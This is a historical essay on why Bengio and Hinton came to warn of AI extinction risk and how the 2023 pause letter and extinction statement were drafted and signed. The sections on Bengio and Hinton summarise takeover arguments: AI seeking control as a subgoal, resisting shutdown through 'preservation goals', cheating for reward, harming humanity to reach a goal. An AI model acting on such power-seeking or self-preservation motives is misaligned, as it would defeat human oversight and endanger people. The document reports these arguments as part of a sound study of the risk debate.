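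Bengio signed the pause letter on 29 March. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, published soon afterwards, he admitted that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" and cited the unexpected acceleration of AI as the reason. But his main fears in this post were political disinformation, the concentration of power in a few companies, and competition that would make those companies less careful and less open. He wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He also distanced himself from longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future, because he considered remote risks uncertain and the harm to living people tangible. On 18 May he was still making a similar case. Bove (2023), in *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race threatens*,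 reported his fear for "the very nature of truth".

Four days later Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which sets out in numbered hypotheses and claims how people could lose control of AI. He begins with the idea that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a person. Such a computer would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, combine what all the copies had learned and read the whole internet. If it pursued goals that did not fully include human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm in reaching them. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because humans are the main obstacle. Bengio claims only that somebody could build such a system. He thinks the simplest route to disaster is a person deliberately using an AI to kill a great many people.

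The extinction statement appeared eight days after Bengio's post, with his name near the top. The Center for AI Safety had already published a discussion of his arguments, as DW noted. In June he answered the objection that it is too early to guard against machines nobody understands yet. "I used to think exactly like this," he wrote. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had shortened his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20.

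In the August essay, Bengio gives several more causes. He credits a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May with explaining why machines that reached human level would automatically pass it. Auto-GPT, a program that turned a language model into an agent that could act on the internet, showed him how easily someone could give such a model goals. He "started reading more about AI safety" and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild.

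### Hinton's forecast of 2070

Hinton said less about the subject in public before 2023, but a conversation in 2015 shows that he already accepted much of the argument. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Nick Bostrom, describes a meeting at the Royal Society in London where both men spoke. Bostrom complained to the audience that people tended to think controlling advanced AI was either hopeless or so easy that it would happen automatically. Near the end of the meeting, Hinton told him that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", that he thought controlling it was hopeless, and that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

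The reporter then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology makes her respond to it, but that less intelligent beings have otherwise seldom controlled more intelligent ones.

Three years later he told Ford that humanity faced two much bigger threats than AI: nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student who makes a contagious, lethal virus with a long incubation period. People should worry about those, he said, "not ultra-intelligent systems". He saw a reasonable chance that a machine would pass for human in a two-hour conversation 10 to 100 years later. He also expected neural networks to take a long time to reason as well as people.

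These views are compatible. Someone can believe that a machine smarter than people would be uncontrollable and still worry more about viruses if they think such a machine is fifty years away.

### Hinton in 2023

The New York Times reported on 1 May that Hinton had left Google. The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, whose interviewer met him ten minutes after the announcement, reports that he had been unable to sleep for months. He had evidently become alarmed well before he spoke out, and his job was one reason for the delay. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and that "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that". In the same interview he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent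 than people.

In the first week of May, Hinton told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but might be soon, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* reported. He signed the extinction statement at the end of the month. In June he told a technology conference in Toronto that existential risk was "not just science fiction" and listed five other kinds of harm (Hemmadi, 2023, *Existential risk of AI is 'not just science fiction'*). By October he had not softened his view, but he was "quite optimistic that people are listening", as CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* (2023) reported.

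Hinton had spent his career building artificial networks partly to understand the brain, and for years he assumed that the brain worked better than they did. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* says he changed his mind after seeing how far AI had come in the previous five years. He cut his estimate of how long it would take AI to outsmart people from up to 50 years to between 5 and 20.

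He explained the comparison in a later interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Engineers can run 10,000 identical copies of one network on different data, then share what each copy learns by applying its changes in connection strength to all the others. People cannot do this, because every brain is wired differently and one person's connection strengths would be useless to another. They have to use language instead, and Bengio, repeating Hinton's point, puts the rate of speech at 39 bits a second. At that rate, a person would need about 13,000 years to read out a network's trillion connection strengths, at 16 bits each.

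Hinton then gives a reason why such machines might take control. To reach the goal people gave it, a system needs to set itself smaller ones, just as a traveller going home must first get to an airport. More control over the world helps with almost any goal, so a clever system will try to get it. Safety researchers had been making this argument for years, and a version of it appeared in the research document attached to the 2015 open letter that Hinton signed. Asked in the interview why machines would decide to take over, he repeated a senior European Commission official's answer that people had made such a mess of things, "why wouldn't they?" That is the only conversation he mentions. He acknowledges that other people had discussed the risks much more than he had, and calls himself a "latecomer", but he doesn't credit anyone with persuading him.

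The comparison between brains and computers was not entirely new to Hinton either. In 2018 he had told Ford that he could not give him his own connection strengths, and that they would be useless to Ford anyway. He had also predicted that very advanced AI would consist of communities of systems, because a community can see more data than one system can. But he expected those systems to learn from one another as people do, and he thought it would be a long time before they reasoned well. In 2023 he added the belief that artificial networks might already be as good as brains. His accounts attribute this belief to the progress of the systems and not to anything a safety researcher told him, which supports the capability explanation.

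### Sorting the causes

| | Colleagues and books | Abilities of new systems | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Russell's *Human Compatible*; reading about AI safety in 2023; Hinton's talk in May 2023 | ChatGPT's command of language; GPT-4's reasoning; Auto-GPT's ability to act online | His own research on reasoning; competition among companies after ChatGPT; his grandchild |
| Hinton | None named | Rapid progress in AI, especially language models | His comparison of digital networks with brains |

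Bengio names as many colleagues and books as new systems, but the dates suggest that the systems mattered more. He heard Hinton's talk after he had signed the pause letter, and he turned to the safety literature only after ChatGPT had unsettled him. Russell's book is the only item in his first column from before November 2022, and he says it left his basic outlook unchanged. Hinton also influenced him, though Hinton was not a safety researcher. The two had known each other for years through small research meetings funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. LeCun belonged to the same group and reached the opposite conclusion.

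Hinton knew people who worked on AI safety. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that he advised students at a university event to join them, naming his former student Sutskever and two Toronto professors, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud. He cited them to show that top researchers took the subject seriously, but did not say they had convinced him.

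If the two men's explanations are accurate, advances in AI capabilities set off the change, and for Hinton they may explain nearly all of it. But people who explain a change of mind tend to remember the event that set it off and forget what they already believed. Bengio and Hinton also had some reason to prefer this explanation, since a scientist looks better revising his views in response to new evidence than conceding that a student was right eight years earlier. Bengio thanks Krueger in a list of fifteen people at the end of the August essay, without mentioning their quarrel.

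Some of Bengio's recollections closely match the record. He writes that he used to think it good that some people studied AI safety, and in 2018 he did say it was fine, but he leaves out that he also suspected fears about AI were a distraction. His memory of his earlier timeline is less reliable. He recalled it as 20 to 100 years in June 2023 and as "decades to centuries" in August, but in a 2022 post he had argued that there was no scientific basis for predicting a date. Less than a year and a half after that post, he was 95 per cent confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive in 5 to 20 years, a kind of forecast he used to consider unscientific.

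Hinton's memory of his timeline is better supported, since every estimate he gave or recalled put human-level AI decades away. But only his sense of urgency came late. In 2015 he was already more pessimistic about controlling AI than most of the people then paid to study it.

Later interviews add little about why either man changed his position. Bengio told Robert Wiblin that he wanted his children to have a future and live in a democracy, and that even a 1 per cent chance of disaster was unacceptable. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton put the chance of catastrophe within 20 years at 20 per cent.

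### Old arguments and new evidence

Bengio's June FAQ includes a short calculation that helps to show how an old argument could have mattered even if a new system set off the change. Bengio asks readers to estimate the probability of four statements, assuming that governments pass no relevant new rules:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
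- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect humanity.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

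If B and C are independent, the middle term is the chance that at least one of them happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of B is 10 per cent, C 20 per cent and D 50 per cent. The middle term is then 28 per cent. Someone who puts A at 5 per cent gets a total risk of 0.7 per cent, and someone who raises A to 50 per cent gets 7 per cent. But someone who thinks that B and C are impossible, or that the defences will certainly work, gets zero whatever probability they give A.

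ChatGPT and GPT-4 were mainly evidence about how soon superhuman machines might arrive, and much weaker evidence about whether such machines would turn against their makers. They could intensify a worry that someone already had. This fits Hinton's case well. By 2015 he already doubted that people could control a superhuman machine, so once he expected one within 20 years, nobody had to persuade him that it was dangerous. He may have learned the argument from Bostrom or other safety researchers, or he may have worked it out alone, since his analogy with parents and children requires no specialist knowledge.

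In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July that recent advances had led all three Turing laureates, including LeCun, to revise their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. If Bengio was right about LeCun, all three raised their estimate of A, but only Bengio and Hinton signed. LeCun's trust in engineers' safeguards, which he had defended against Russell in 2019, amounts to a low estimate of C. So the three seem to have disagreed mostly about an argument that was several years old. LeCun had heard it directly from Russell and rejected it, so hearing an argument early prepares a person for new evidence only if he accepts at least some of it.

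It is harder to say when Bengio accepted it. He heard the case from Krueger in 2015 and from Russell in 2017, but still called the scenarios unrealistic in 2018. Perhaps *Human Compatible* persuaded him in 2019 that the problem was real but remote, as he now recalls, and ChatGPT then convinced him that it was near. The order of his public warnings suggests a later date. In April 2023 he wrote mainly about people misusing AI, which is closer to B, and he made the full case for C only in late May, after reading more about safety. This evidence is imperfect, because in April he was defending the pause letter to readers who thought it alarmist, and he may have chosen the fears they would most easily accept.

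If Bengio did learn most of the argument that spring, his years of acquaintance with safety researchers mattered less than their published work. His May post draws on that literature for its central ideas, including the smaller goals a machine might set itself and the ways it might cheat to obtain its reward. Someone with no friends in the field could have read the same papers, although Bengio knew some of the researchers and could judge whether they were serious. This favours a version of the ties explanation in which field-building mattered because it had produced arguments that an alarmed scientist could read.

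One of those arguments, that machines would resist being switched off, is now central to his warnings. Krueger had copied out a passage about it for him in 2015. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports his 2026 warning that AI systems could develop "preservation goals" and become competitors to humanity.

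## The March 2023 pause letter as a first test of the network

Two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute asked many of the same scientists to sign a pause letter that made a much bigger request. The letter, about 600 words long, proposed a halt that would have cost the leading labs money. Bengio and Russell signed, along with tens of thousands of people, most of whom had no connection to the institute. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, although all three had attended the institute's Asilomar conference six years earlier.

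### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute wanted outsiders to be able to verify the six-month halt in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that outside auditors would oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute's requests to governments included new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

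The pause had to cover all the leading labs at once, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) speculated that the companies would like a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to continue. OpenAI had recently written that developers might "at some point" need independent review before training new systems, and might need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter quoted this statement and replied, "That point is now."

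The letter's drafters asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all the jobs, replace humanity, or take control of civilisation. A reader who cared about only one of these dangers could find it in the letter. The drafters did not use the word "extinction".

The drafters also drew on a decade of safety research and field-building. They quote the Asilomar principles in the opening paragraph, and in the notes they cite books by Russell, Bostrom and Tegmark and a paper co-written by Hendrycks. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed the support of more than 5,000 scientists who had signed those principles, saying they shared the view that nobody should develop powerful AI until its risks were manageable. This claim was overstated, since the principle quoted in the letter is only that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care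 and resources".

### How the first signatures came in

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when someone asked them to sign. Bengio was therefore involved before the letter went public, so the date Mila gives for his signature, 29 March, is probably the day of the announcement rather than the day he decided to sign.

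*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute wrote personally to hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry, and got their signatures, weeks before publication. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March and newspapers had the letter on 29 March, so anyone who saw a text naming GPT-4 as a released system had about two weeks at most to sign it. Collecting hundreds of expert signatures that quickly is easier for an organisation that already knows many of the experts.

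Struckman and Kupiec do not report how many of these people had dealt with the institute before. They asked in their questionnaire when and how each signatory first heard of the letter, but they did not publish the answers, which would have been useful evidence on this point.

Bengio also approached colleagues himself. The one approach that Brownell describes, to Richard Sutton, failed.

### Two dates and a list of false names

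The letter is dated 22 March, and the institute treats that date as its anniversary. On 22 March 2024, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the institute had put it out "one year ago today". But most people first saw the letter a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023) copied the text to a discussion forum in *FLI open letter* at 04:04 on 29 March. Kahn (2023) covered it for Fortune in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* at 6:34 that morning, New York time.

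The institute put the letter under embargo, but someone shared it on social media too early. If the forum uses universal time, Stein-Perlman posted the letter four minutes after midnight in New York, which looks like when the embargo ended. So the institute's official date for the letter is 22 March, though it launched publicly on 29 March.

The leak caused trouble because people could add false names to the list. Before the embargo ended, Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top, so Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop work. Aguirre told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then came back, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake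 Signatures'*, relaying a Guardian report, adds the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun to the false names. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

The institute stopped displaying new signatures until its checks caught up. It posted a notice saying it had directly verified the names near the top, and gave an email address for corrections.

People doubted the real signatures too, and some who worked in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of the list. Tegmark vouched for Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, confirmed to The Logic that Bengio had signed knowingly. Personal contacts therefore helped the institute both obtain signatures and prove that they were genuine. It could check quickly with someone it had written to directly, but not with thousands of strangers who had filled in a web form.

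The false names and the checking also help to explain why the published totals disagree so much.

| Date | Signatures | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Over 1,100 | Kahn |
| 31 March 2023 | Over 30,000 | Akhil |
| 1 April 2023 | About 1,800 | The Asia Business Daily |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | The institute |
| May 2023 | Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| March 2024 | More than 30,000 | Aguirre |
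| 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

The newsletter's total of 30,000 probably included everyone who had filled in the form, while the Guardian's 1,800 included only the names on display, since the number of signatures cannot have fallen that far overnight. By 5 May the institute had presumably worked through most of the backlog. The figure of 50,000 is harder to explain, because it is about 18,000 higher than the institute's count three years later. Struckman and Kupiec may have used a total that included unchecked entries. The institute's own figure of just under 32,000 is the safest to use.

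Most of these people cannot have had earlier ties to safety researchers, so their signatures favour the capability explanation. Many people had become alarmed at once, two weeks after GPT-4's release. But the letter owed its fame to prominent signatories rather than to the crowd. Kahn's headline named Musk and Wozniak, and Struckman and Kupiec say the expert signatures gave the letter its credibility.

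### What the early signatories believed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know whether the early signatories agreed with the letter. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses. They also emailed nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, since those people would at least receive a message from an MIT account. They asked for half-hour interviews and offered online forms to anyone short of time. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails, and spoke to 21 signatories. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and heads of companies.

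Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anyone on the list expected one. A large majority also did not share what one respondent called the "apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the institute had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, the Rice University computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

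They signed anyway because they wanted people to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates expected that the letter could affect the public because of who else was signing.

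Many interviewees worried most about problems they could already see. Vardi expected more convincing phishing emails, and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Others talked about lost jobs, the power of a few companies, or the badly paid workers who label training data. Winfield said it was "just bad engineering" that developers were releasing products they did not understand.

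A few had concerns closer to those of safety researchers. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, described a system that does exactly what its objective specifies, though nobody can know beforehand what that will be. Russell makes a similar argument in *Human Compatible*.

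Vardi's answers are especially useful because he already had a tie to the institute as one of its grant holders. That may have made him more willing to consider its letter, though he did not give it as a reason. The tie had evidently not persuaded him that extinction was close, since he told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us". His signature is still part of the shift in elite opinion, but it is poor evidence that his own beliefs changed.

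The study has serious limits, most of which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. It was a course paper without peer review, the sample was very small and weighted towards MIT, and about three quarters of the people they emailed contributed nothing. They surveyed only signatories, so they could not learn why other scientists refused to sign. They also let interviewees approve how the paper represented them, which made the quotations more reliable but gave people a chance to tidy up their views.

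The timing of the interviews is another problem. Struckman and Kupiec held most of them in late April and early May, when it was already clear that the labs were carrying on and interviewees could more comfortably say they had never expected a pause. Musk said the same in June, according to Fortune (2023), and Tegmark did so in September. But on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute had described a pause by the competing companies as its "central hope".

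Signs of doubt appeared from the beginning, though. In that day's newsletter, Akhil recalled how physicists had petitioned the US government in 1945 not to use atomic bombs to force Japan to surrender. The government used them anyway, and Akhil asked readers how likely AI labs were to stop.

### The cost of a long letter with a specific demand

Tegmark defended the letter on other grounds. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said that progress had been faster than many people expected, and that these people were anxious but afraid of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". He said his main goal had been to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

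By that standard the letter did well. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Jones (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported that twelve members of the European Parliament had responded by calling for rules on large general-purpose models and a global summit. Three international standards bodies cited the letter, and witnesses discussed it at a US Senate hearing on defence. Jones was writing for the institute and chose encouraging examples, but these events can be checked and happened within weeks of the letter's publication.

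Because the demand was specific, people could also refuse it over its details. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). His complaint had merit, because another lab could not have known exactly where the limit was. The institute suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it, but OpenAI had not published those details for GPT-4. Altman also said that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5.

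Other people objected to the pause itself. Gates did not think asking one group to stop would solve the problem. Some critics feared a pause would let other countries catch up, but the institute replied that six months was too short for that. Yudkowsky, who agreed that the danger was extreme, thought the institute was asking for far too little and wanted an indefinite halt.

The letter's length caused further difficulties. One participant in an online discussion among people worried about AI thought a six-month pause would be good but refused to sign, because they did not believe any audit could prove a future system safe beyond a reasonable doubt and they distrusted the appeal to governments. They would have signed a shorter letter that asked only for the pause.

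To support the letter's first sentence, the institute cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Gebru was among those who then attacked the letter as sensationalist and a distraction from present harms. The Asia Business Daily also reported that researchers whose work the letter cited considered it an overstatement.

Struckman and Kupiec take a more favourable view, praising the institute for making a concrete proposal, which they think brought experts together and started hundreds of conversations. This is plausible, because a call for a six-month halt gives journalists and politicians something definite to argue about. The long list of concerns may also have helped, since Vardi could sign because he wanted regulation and Koppel because he feared extinction.

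Rosman told the students that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he had signed because he agreed with it "on average". Many academics can sign on those terms, but a chief executive who signed would have had to explain why the company was still training its next model. None of the three leading chief executives signed, despite years of acquaintance with the institute.

### Who signed again in May

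The Center for AI Safety later explained that it wanted its statement, unlike the pause letter, to establish a consensus about risk. The statement was only 22 words long and proposed no policy, so it avoided most of the objections people had raised in March. Its single sentence also focused on extinction, the idea that many of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees liked least.

Some people signed both the pause letter and the May statement. Those among the first fifty names on the Center for AI Safety's page include Bengio, Russell, Barto, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI. Tegmark also signed both. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Gates signed only the May statement, as did Hinton, who was still working for Google in March.

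Other March signatories refused to sign the second statement. The psychologist Gary Marcus had signed the pause letter because the release of GPT-4 alarmed him. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus*, he said he was not very concerned about extinction, at least for now, because the scenarios were not concrete enough. He worried more generally that companies were building systems they could not control well. He had therefore been willing to support a pause, the stronger of the two policies, without accepting the second statement's stronger claim about risk.

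Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, made the same choice. He had signed the March letter because he worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data without consent. In late May Tegmark emailed to invite him to sign the extinction statement. Brena considered it but told Brownell that "something was off about this one". He thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science, and he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

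Tegmark's email to Brena suggests that the organisers also found new people to contact through the pause letter. Any link the institute made this way dates from March 2023, so it is not an earlier tie. A May signature obtained through such a link would be evidence of energetic organising after GPT-4, but it would not support the explanation based on earlier academic ties.

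## How the sentence was worded and the signatures gathered

In 2015 Krueger complained that the Future of Life Institute's research document had been toned down to win wider support. That year's open letter covered most of AI research and never used the word "extinction". The statement he started eight years later also needed wide support, but it used the word and left out almost everything else.

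### Krueger's proposal

In April 2023 Krueger asked in New Scientist why more experts weren't "weighing in" on the danger when AI was improving so fast. Less than six weeks later, several hundred people had done so on a web page run by the Center for AI Safety. Krueger has told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he initiated the statement. He repeats this in *Diary of a Doomer* and in a 2026 interview with Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*

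Krueger does not say in the memoir or the interview whom he approached first, or when. He doesn't claim to have asked Bengio, his former supervisor, who is an obvious guess. If Bengio signed because Krueger asked him, that would be excellent evidence that academic ties helped produce the statement. But Bengio had his own reasons to sign by then, since he had published his argument about rogue AI eight days before the statement came out.

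Hinton probably signed after 1 May, when news broke that he had left Google, although several people still working at Google signed too. By late May the Future of Life Institute was using his name, along with those of Bengio and Amodei, to invite others. The organisers therefore seem to have collected some of their most valuable signatures early, and within weeks. Earlier academic ties would explain this speed, but so would the simpler possibility that busy people answer quickly when asked to endorse one sentence.

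Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, suggested the statement, but Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, hosted it, checked hundreds of identities and briefed reporters. The Center didn't mention Krueger in its press release, and his name comes 53rd on its list of signatories as of 31 May. Hendrycks comes lower, after more than 130 others. The organisers put the famous names at the top, so the order of the list is weak evidence of who signed first.

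### What the sentence leaves out

Hendrycks told the New York Times that the statement was short in order to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. If a letter makes ten independent claims and a reader has a 90 per cent chance of accepting each one, the chance that the reader accepts all ten is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). The loss is usually smaller in practice, because a person who accepts one argument about AI risk is more likely to accept the next, and some people sign letters they only half agree with, but each added claim still gives somebody a reason to refuse.

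The sentence gives no cause of extinction, and the people behind it would have struggled to agree on one. Krueger told Mattila that many people in AI safety think almost exclusively about technical failures, in which engineers lose control of a system. He thinks the cause is more likely to be social. For example, a company might knowingly build a system that pursues profit above everything else, because companies that do so will beat those that don't. Bengio thought the simplest route to disaster was a person who deliberately used AI to kill. Hinton worried that machines would seek control because control helps with almost any goal. All three could sign a sentence about "the risk of extinction from AI", but one of them might not have signed a sentence that first explained how extinction would happen.

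The statement also gives no probability. In 2026 Krueger put the end of humanity at "more likely than not" if AI development continues on its present course. Very few professors would have signed that estimate. Including any figure would also have required signatories to make the kind of forecast Bengio had called unscientific a year before the statement. Without a figure, a scientist could endorse the statement on the grounds that nobody knew the odds.

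Leaving out a remedy did the most to widen the list of signatories. Krueger now wants enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do, and he has suggested that the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei run companies that depend on those chips. The word "mitigating" suited all four because it covers both a ban on new systems and a few more safety tests before each release. As DW noted, the sentence also doesn't assign responsibility to anyone, so a "global priority" could be a duty for the United Nations, national governments or the companies themselves.

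Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where labs should stop. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance. But his objection no longer applied, because the new statement did not ask labs to stop.

The Center for AI Safety put some of what it had left out of the sentence into the surrounding text, which nobody had to sign. In an introduction on its page, the center acknowledges that people are discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", a courtesy to researchers who thought the harms of current systems deserved more attention. In the press release, the center also says that addressing harms people already feel is crucial, and it specifies that the extinction risk comes from "advanced, future AI systems", whereas the sentence itself doesn't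 distinguish between future systems and ChatGPT.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

The sentence ends by comparing AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war, which conveys the size of the problem without a number. Almost everyone agrees that governments should work to prevent both, even in years when neither seems likely. A reader who accepts that AI belongs with them accepts that governments should act, without having to decide when or how.

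Hendrycks drew a different lesson from each comparison in the Center for AI Safety's press release. He said the public wasn't thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so governments should set up institutions for AI before they need them. He cited nuclear war as an example of successful cooperation between countries and asked for "the same level of effort" on AI. He also said people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before anyone built an atomic bomb. His optimism about nuclear weapons is open to question, since countries still have thousands of them. But the comparison worked well for recruiting signatories, because it gave experts on other dangers a reason to speak about AI. The signatories included Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, and Carl Robichaud, who made grants on nuclear weapons for Longview Philanthropy.

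The sentence does not mention climate change, although the climate writers Bill McKibben and Andrew Revkin and the climate scientist Alan Robock all signed it. In an online discussion among people worried about AI, some participants thought the omission was wise. They expected a comparison with climate change to provoke Americans on both the left and the right, and doubted that many people would rank the two dangers together. These participants were outsiders guessing at the organisers' reasons. Another participant was not reassured by the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, because governments spend so little on either.

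The phrase "societal-scale risks" came from the center, which also uses it to describe its mission. It covers many disasters that fall short of extinction, such as a pandemic that kills millions or a war that destroys several countries. The sentence therefore places human extinction alongside disasters that most people would survive. Its wording presupposes that AI poses a risk of extinction, because nobody can mitigate a risk that does not exist. A hurried reader, however, may take the second half as the main claim and conclude that AI is roughly as dangerous as a pandemic.

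The center used the strongest reading of the sentence in its press release, which it headed with the claim that the risk of extinction from AI was "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that the two should be priorities alongside each other. A person might want governments to give two dangers similar attention without thinking them equally large, because one is likelier and the other is more neglected.

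### How the invitations worked

Ramón Brena, the retired AI researcher in Mexico who had signed the pause letter, received one of the invitations by email in late May. It came from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and its subject line, Brownell reports, was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark described the attached statement as "new and concise" and wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks". The last few words closely match the introduction on the Center for AI Safety's page, so Tegmark was probably adapting material the center had given him.

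The email shows how a few early signatures helped to obtain later ones. Someone who had never heard of the Center for AI Safety could still recognise two winners of the Turing Award. From Amodei's name, the recipient could tell that the head of a leading AI company did not regard the statement as an attack on the industry. Tegmark may have left out Altman and Hassabis, who were at least as well known, because they had not yet signed or because he thought a retired academic would find them less persuasive. In the online discussion mentioned above, one participant passed on a comment that the signatories were impressive but the organisation behind the statement seemed untrustworthy. A reader who shared that view would have had little reason beyond the famous names to take the statement seriously.

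The email also shows one organisation using its contacts to help another. Anthony Aguirre told Brownell that the institute had reached out to "some people in its network" about signing. By then the institute had run two conferences and a grant programme, and two months earlier it had collected tens of thousands of signatures. This work had given it more contacts than a small nonprofit in San Francisco could have gathered in a few weeks.

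The names made Brena consider signing, but he declined. He found the comparison with pandemics manipulative and called the idea that AI would wipe people out "anthropomorphic", meaning that it gives machines human motives. He also thought it drew attention away from harms that were already happening. When he later learned that Open Philanthropy had funded both the institute and the center, he said the links between such organisations deserved more scrutiny. His refusal shows that famous names did not always persuade others to sign, but one case cannot show how often the method failed.

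The organisers did not invite everybody. Richard Sutton, who had turned down Bengio's request to sign the pause letter, told Brownell he supposed nobody had approached him about the second statement because "it was clear what my position was going to be". Avoiding people who are expected to refuse is a sensible way to save time, but a long list of eminent signatories gathered that way shows that many experts agree and gives little indication of how many do not. Elon Musk, whose name led much of the coverage of the pause letter, is also missing from the list of 31 May. People in the online discussion wondered whether the organisers had failed to reach him or had chosen to leave out such a controversial figure.

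Parts of the list are grouped by subject. Nine physicists and astronomers appear one after another, and ten philosophers appear together further down. Either the center sorted the names before publishing them, or signatories had passed the invitation around their own fields. The last third of the list includes many professors from less famous universities in dozens of countries, some of whom teach music, art or chemistry. Benjamin Rosman, the South African computer scientist who had agreed with the pause letter "on average", is among them. Many of these people may have received the same kind of email as Brena. If so, the institute's contacts from March supplied many of the names, while older acquaintances mattered more near the top of the list.

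### Checking the names

After the false signatures on the pause letter, the center verified people by email or through personal contact before displaying their names. It asked those who filled in its web form to reply to a message sent to the address they had given. Someone helping the organisers said in the online discussion that signatories had to confirm a work address, which is much harder to fake than a private one. The team still had to check some entries by hand because it could not tell whether the address belonged to the person named.

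The same helper said that the center was publishing only the names of people above a certain level of standing. The team thought this would give the statement more authority, and deciding who qualified took time. The list therefore includes only signatories the organisers considered notable, so it does not represent everyone who wanted to sign.

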